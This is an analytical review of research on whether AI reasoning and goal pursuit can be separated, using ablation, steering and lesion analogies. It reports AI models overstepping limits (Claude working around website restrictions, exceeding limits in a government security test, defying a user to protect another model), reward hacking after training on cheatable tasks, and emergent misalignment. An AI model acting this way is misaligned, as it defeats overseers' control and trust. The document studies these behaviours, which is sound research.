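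Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how the company deliberately trained a large model on 80 sets of tasks in which cheating could earn a high score. In simulations, the resulting model was willing to take harmful actions to succeed at a task, and it misbehaved more than it had before this training. This before-and-after comparison is better than most lesion studies allow, because most patients were not tested before their lesions.

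The model seems to have acquired a narrow goal. It appeared well behaved in tests with no clear grader, and the researchers found no evidence that it tried to preserve itself or cared about reward beyond the current task. Training had given it a strong drive, but a task had to trigger it. This gives some support both to Soares, who would expect training to produce persistence and a goal, and to his critics, who would expect these to be tied to the task.

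### Claude and the restrictions it worked around

Persistence also shows up in ordinary models. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude worked around restrictions on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies, instead of stopping. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic judged that the cases it had found did minimal harm, but cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

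Claude was already working on something in these cases, so they are evidence about persistence, not initiation. We would expect them if training rewards finishing tasks more reliably than giving up at the right moment. But a collection of incidents doesn't show how often Claude stops when it should. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports a rate for one unusual setting, a British government security test in which a Claude model exceeded the intended limits in 9 of 43 runs.

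After reviewing earlier security incidents, Anthropic concluded that its models had never stopped trying to solve their assigned exercises, and that in some cases they tried to end the task. This fits a drive limited to the assigned task and is hard to reconcile with a hidden long-term aim. But Anthropic has also published case studies in which a model went against a user's instructions because of its own motivation, for instance to protect another model. The critics' account does not explain those cases well, because no user had supplied the goal. A model could have learned the goal of protecting another model without reinforcement learning, from human text in which people often protect one another.

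### Scientist AI

If training on long tasks makes models persistent and training with graders makes them seek reward, one way to get intelligence without drive is to avoid training a system to act. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, proposes such a system, called Scientist AI. It would develop theories to explain observations, then use them to answer questions and estimate how uncertain each answer is. People could use it to do scientific research, check other AI systems' plans for danger, and help build more capable AI safely.

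Bengio and colleagues want to prevent agency from emerging by accident. One method is to fix a training objective that doesn't depend on interacting with the world, so that the system would gain nothing in training by influencing events. Another is to ask it only about hypothetical situations. For example, a public forecast that a bank will collapse may help cause the collapse, so a system that pursues accuracy could have a reason to make self-fulfilling predictions. Asking what would happen if nobody saw the forecast removes that reason.

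A working Scientist AI would be the best evidence yet that intelligence and drive can be acquired separately, because it would have learned to reason without learning to pursue outcomes. Bengio founded a non-profit, LawZero, in 2025 to develop the idea, but the proposal is an argument about design and does not include a working system.

Today's language models offer a partial precedent. Hägele and colleagues point out that before reinforcement learning, a language model is not an optimiser, meaning that it doesn't steer towards a fixed target. Yet it has learned a great deal about the world by predicting text. But such a model can imitate people who have goals, so leaving out reinforcement learning may not eliminate goal pursuit entirely.

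It is less clear how much prediction alone can achieve. Yudkowsky and Soares would expect the hardest scientific problems to require a system that chooses its own experiments and keeps going when they fail. Scientist AI could suggest the most informative experiment, but people or other machines would have to decide to run it, handle any failures and report the results. They would supply the persistence, much as J.P.'s teachers did when they kept him at his schoolwork.

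## Ablation and steering: lesion experiments on artificial networks

A stroke damages a brain once, in a place nobody chose, but in an artificial system researchers can remove any part, see what changes, put it back and remove another. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, did this to a simulation of the MOS 6502, a chip from early home computers. Engineers understand the chip completely, so Jonas and Kording could check whether the methods of neuroscience led to the right account of it.

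The chip has 3,510 transistors (tiny electrical switches). Jonas and Kording removed each one in turn and checked whether the chip could still start three games (Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall). Removing any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. The other 385 each stopped one or two games, and someone could mistake those that stopped only Donkey Kong for "Donkey Kong transistors".

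No transistor is specific to Donkey Kong. Each helps with some simple operation, such as adding two numbers, that many programs use, so disabling it breaks any game that needs that operation. Jonas and Kording think the lesions would have been more informative if the chip had performed only one operation at a time.

Passing an IQ test and running one's own day each involve many operations, as did the games on the chip. If a lesion leaves someone able to pass the test but unable to run their day, it shows that the two tasks differ in at least one operation, but not which one. Perfect control over the damage doesn't solve this problem for either the chip or AI systems.

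### How to lesion a network

A language model turns each piece of text into a long list of numbers, called activations, and passes the list through a stack of layers. Each layer reads the list and adds its own contribution:

new activations = old activations + layer's contribution

To ablate a layer, or a small part of one, researchers replace its output with zeros, its average output, or its output for unrelated text. The trained connections don't change, so the model returns to normal once the researchers stop replacing the output.

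Steering leaves every part in place and shifts the activations in a chosen direction:

steered activations = activations + α × v

Here v is the direction and α sets how far the activations move along it. A common way to find v is to run the model on examples that show some trait and on others that don't, then subtract the second group's average activations from the first's. If a model with only two activations averaged (3, 1) with the trait and (1, 1) without it, v would be (2, 0). Setting α to −1 would then change activations of (4, 5) to (2, 5), which weakens the trait and leaves the second activation unchanged. Steering is more like a drug than a lesion because researchers can adjust its strength and use it to either strengthen or weaken the trait.

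These methods avoid several problems with evidence from patients. Researchers can test the same network before and after the damage. They can also report every lesion they make, whereas doctors select striking patients. In *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer*, a fable about brain research, a neuropsychologist similarly collects a hundred computers that have been hit with hammers and selects the few with a fault only in the video output. Researchers can also remove an equal number of random parts, as *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment* (2026) did, to check that an effect depends on which parts are removed.

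### A maze network that ignored the cheese

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, steered a network that other researchers had trained to find cheese in mazes. During training, the cheese was always near the top right corner. When the cheese was elsewhere, the network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes headed for the corner, so it seemed to have two goals.

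For each maze, the researchers recorded the network's activations with and without the cheese. They called the difference the "cheese vector". When they subtracted this vector in 100 mazes, the network became much less likely to turn towards the cheese where the routes to the cheese and the corner split. It could still navigate, and tended to carry on towards the corner.

Subtracting the vector often had the same effect as preventing the network from perceiving the cheese. So although the result resembles a smoker losing the urge to smoke, it may be closer to a smoker who still has the urge but can't see the packet on the table. Adding the vector did not make the network seek cheese more, which also fits the perceptual explanation. If the network had already detected the cheese, detecting it again would make little difference.

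Mini and colleagues could also change where the network went. They found 11 grids of activations, halfway through the network, that tracked the position of the cheese. When they set just one of the 32,768 activations at that stage, chosen from these grids, to a high value, the network often went to the matching place in the maze. The same navigation skill could therefore serve many destinations, which is a very small example of free combination. However, the edits could not steer the network to some places, and moving the real cheese worked better than any edit, so the network must have had other ways of tracking it. The edit may also have given the network a false belief about where the cheese was without changing its goal.

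### Turning a trait up or down

Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors in 2025 to steer character traits in language models. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), researchers can extract a persona vector automatically from a plain-language description of the trait. Subtracting the vector suppresses the trait without retraining.

Moderate steering seems to do little harm to general ability. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Panickssery and colleagues in which it lowered scores by a couple of percentage points on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects. Stronger steering made the models' writing worse. Like an IQ test, MMLU measures ability with an examiner's help.

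How well a model keeps its general ability when steered may depend on the trait being steered. *Steering at the Source* (2026) describes steering only the few attention heads that affect a model's style. Attention heads are small parts of a layer that carry information from one word to another. For ordinary personality traits, steering only these heads preserved general ability better than steering whole layers. For harmful personas, the advantage was less consistent, and the researchers concluded that harmful responses come from circuits that partly overlap with those for factual reasoning and following instructions. If so, a model's manner is easier to separate from its intelligence than its aims are.

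Yap (2026), in *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors*, steered traits closer to drive, including autonomy, persistence and deference. Yap tested the model, a version of Qwen 3.5, in 50 scenarios where it could search the web, run code, handle files or ask the user for help. Without steering, 78% of its actions were requests for help. With moderate steering towards autonomy, that share fell to 5%, and the number of other actions rose from 0.3 to 2.1 per scenario.

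The model presumably had these abilities already, much as KD still had what he needed to respond to reward before he took dopamine drugs. But Yap counted actions without checking whether they were useful, and did not test general ability. Steering at two and a half times the moderate strength stopped the model from acting at all. Steering it towards using tools made 88% of its actions web searches, a little like the compulsions some patients develop on dopamine agonists.

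Yap concludes that steering for any of the study's five traits mainly moves the model along one "agency axis", from asking to acting. The evidence is weaker than it looks because the autonomy score counted every scenario in which the model didn't ask for help. A model that did nothing would therefore get full marks, and so would KD when sitting at home. Steering for persistence and for risk-taking produced the highest autonomy scores, but neither significantly increased the number of actions other than asking, while steering for the other three traits did.

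Yap found a way to increase initiation, but no dose made the model more persistent once it had begun to act. However, 50 scenarios were too few to detect a moderate effect reliably. The direction Yap found for risk-taking predicted very well whether a prompt called for bold or cautious behaviour, but steering along it did not make the model bolder, so the correlation did not identify a cause, as is also true of brain scans.

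### Narrow training that changes broad aims

Betley and colleagues reported in 2025 that training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour can make it behave badly in unrelated situations, an effect they called emergent misalignment. In *BLOCK-EM*, Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) produced it by training a small Llama model on 5,900 examples of incorrect financial advice. On unrelated prompts, the share of misaligned answers rose from 0% to 40%.

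The two researchers then looked for the internal features responsible, where a feature is a direction in the activations that tends to stand for one thing. They kept 20 features that passed two tests: pushing a feature one way made the original model misbehave, and pushing it the other way improved the misaligned model. Next they trained the original model again, with a penalty. Training tries to make a quantity called the loss as small as possible, and in simplified form theirs was

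loss = error on the training examples + λ × (shift in the 20 features)²

The penalty applied only to shifts toward misalignment, and λ set its size. It reduced broad misalignment by an average of 93% across six kinds of bad training data. The model's success at giving the bad advice it was trained to give fell by only about 4%, and incoherent answers rose by less than 3 percentage points.

The penalty acted while the model was learning, so this experiment is evidence about whether drive and intelligence can be acquired separately. The model learned a skill without most of the change in aims that normally came with it. But the skill was narrow, and the researchers checked whether the model's answers were coherent, not how well it reasoned.

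The separation also did not last. With longer training, misalignment returned despite the penalty, even when the researchers froze all the layers after the one they were monitoring. A new search found other features in that same layer that could produce misalignment, so training had apparently produced the same behaviour through different features. Penalising the new features as well kept misalignment lower.

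It is also unclear whether these models acquired a goal. Other AI models judged their answers to separate prompts, but a harmful answer doesn't show that a model would keep pursuing harm when something got in its way. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that the effect is brittle. In its experiments, a few good examples seemed to correct misaligned models almost immediately, but this apparent correction depended largely on the length of the training answers.

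Suppressing a feature that can cause misalignment does not always reduce the misalignment. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026), suppressing a single feature cut the rate of misaligned answers to close to 1% in one model. But in two of the models, suppressing the features that were best at causing misalignment did not reduce it. A feature can therefore be enough to change a model's aims without being necessary for those aims. Lesion experiments alone would not reveal such a feature, which is a good reason to use steering as well.

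### Looking for the opposite lesion

A double dissociation would also require damage that impairs reasoning and spares goal pursuit. In *The LLM Language Network*, AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2024) used a method from brain imaging to look for specialised parts of language models. They showed the models 240 sentences and 240 strings of nonsense words, then ablated the 1% of units that responded most strongly to the sentences compared with the nonsense.

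Removing these units severely damaged language. Asked to continue "The quick brown fox", one model repeated the word "fool". When the same number of randomly chosen units was removed instead, it correctly produced "jumps over the lazy dog". Across ten models, removing as little as 0.125% of the units in this targeted way clearly lowered scores on language tests.

Reasoning was harder to locate. The researchers ablated units that responded more to hard arithmetic than to easy arithmetic. Only three of ten models then did worse on difficult maths problems than they did after random ablation. Reasoning may be spread more widely through these networks than language is, or the arithmetic problems may have been a poor way to find it.

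People who lose language through brain damage can often still reason and do sums. AlKhamissi and colleagues write that this dissociation is "not evident in LLMs", because a model that has lost language cannot understand any question. Reasoning is similarly hard to test in patients with akinetic mutism.

*Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) objects to this method because setting units to zero gives later layers values unlike any they received in training, which can disrupt intact parts, much as diaschisis does in a brain. It suggests that AlKhamissi's group may have removed a few unusual units on which all the models' abilities depend. Removing random units for comparison would not rule this out, because a random sample would probably miss such rare units.

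Later work on narrower abilities found smaller effects. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) reports that removing the 1% of units most involved in a grammatical pattern lowered performance by 7.6% on average, compared with 1.7% for random units. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) found separate circuits for different language functions but also heavy entanglement between them. If even language functions overlap this much, a clean boundary between reasoning and goal pursuit seems unlikely, though the two could still depend on different parts of the network to different degrees.

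### Self-repair

When researchers ablate one part of a language model, later parts often make up for some of the loss. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues measured this in a 7-billion-parameter model in *The Hydra Effect* (2023). They gave it prompts that required a fact, such as which sport Honus Wagner played, and ablated one layer at a time. When they ablated a layer in the middle of the model, later layers restored about 70% of the lost support for the model's preferred answer. If a layer had contributed 10 points to the answer's score, removing it would lower the score by only about 3 points, so the layer would look much less important than it was.

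Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, removed single attention heads and calculated

self-repair = actual change in score − change expected from losing the head

If an attention head contributes 0.5 to the score of the right word, but removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, the remaining 0.3 is self-repair. Researchers found self-repair in several families of models, but it was usually incomplete and varied greatly from word to word. Sometimes it more than made up for the loss, and the model did better without the head.

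Some self-repair is a side effect of rescaling. A model rescales its activations to a standard size before producing an answer. Removing one contribution usually makes the total smaller, so the rescaling amplifies what is left. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this accounts for up to about 30% of self-repair.

Another cause is that later parts normally cancel some of what earlier parts add. Suppose an early part adds 10 points and a later part subtracts 7 in response. Removing the early part also removes the subtraction, so the score falls by only 3 even though no backup has taken over. Such cancelling is common in undamaged models. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found that layers partly reverse the contribution of the layer before in five of seven model families, and that models learn to do this early in their development, while learning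 to predict text. This cancelling may also help explain why steering often needs a very strong push.

Self-repair can make a part look unnecessary for reasoning even though the intact model uses it, just as compensation can in a patient. A brain can take weeks to adapt, but self-repair happens immediately and without learning. Researchers can also measure self-repair as it happens and ablate the parts that compensate.

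### A test of separability

Few researchers have measured both drive and ability while changing parts of a network. *Motivation in Large Language Models* (2026) compares models' reported motivation with their effort, choices and performance, but it changes how tasks are framed rather than the networks themselves.

1. Give a model long tasks with obstacles, in two versions. In one, it gets a single instruction and must carry on alone. In the other, a program asks for each step in turn. Because the steps are the same, the two versions are well matched.
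2. Using half of the tasks, find features that differ between attempts in which the model gets past an obstacle and attempts in which it gives up. Keep the features that change its persistence when researchers push them up or down.
3. On the other half, ablate these features by increasing amounts. Ablate equal numbers of random features for comparison, and check for self-repair.
4. Look for other features whose removal damages reasoning but leaves the model as persistent as before.
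5. Retrain the damaged model and see what comes back.

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* warns that an agent may fail because it lacks the skill, not the goal. The fourth step therefore needs a measure of persistence that doesn't require success, such as how often the model tries something else after a failure. These invented results would be a clear double dissociation:

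| Features removed | Steps solved when prompted | Failures followed by another attempt |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 80% |
| Random | 89% | 79% |
| For persistence | 88% | 5% |
| For reasoning | 40% | 80% |

Researchers could then ablate more features until the model never tried again, which is a more complete loss than a stroke usually causes. If the model still solved each step when prompted, that would be better evidence that reasoning and drive operate separately than any patient has provided. But even a single step takes some persistence, so the researchers should make the steps longer and see when the model starts to fail. If it could solve one-minute problems but not one-hour problems, then reasoning would be separable from drive only on short problems.

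Retraining would test whether ability and persistence can be acquired separately. The researchers could train the damaged model on prompted steps alone and see whether persistence returned as its ability improved. They could also start with an undamaged copy from before reinforcement learning and penalise the persistence features throughout training, as Ustaomeroglu and Qu did with misalignment. They would have to keep searching for persistence features during training, in case new ones developed.

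A copy that became just as capable without becoming persistent would show that reinforcement learning can improve reasoning without adding drive. This result would not show that the copy had learned everything without drive, because the copy would already have learned to predict text written by people with goals. *Where Language Models Fail Like Aphasic Patients and Where They Don't* (2026) recommends studying models that lack a component from the beginning, because its absence is then "exact, verifiable, and reproducible". Nobody yet knows how to build a language model that lacks goal pursuit from the beginning.
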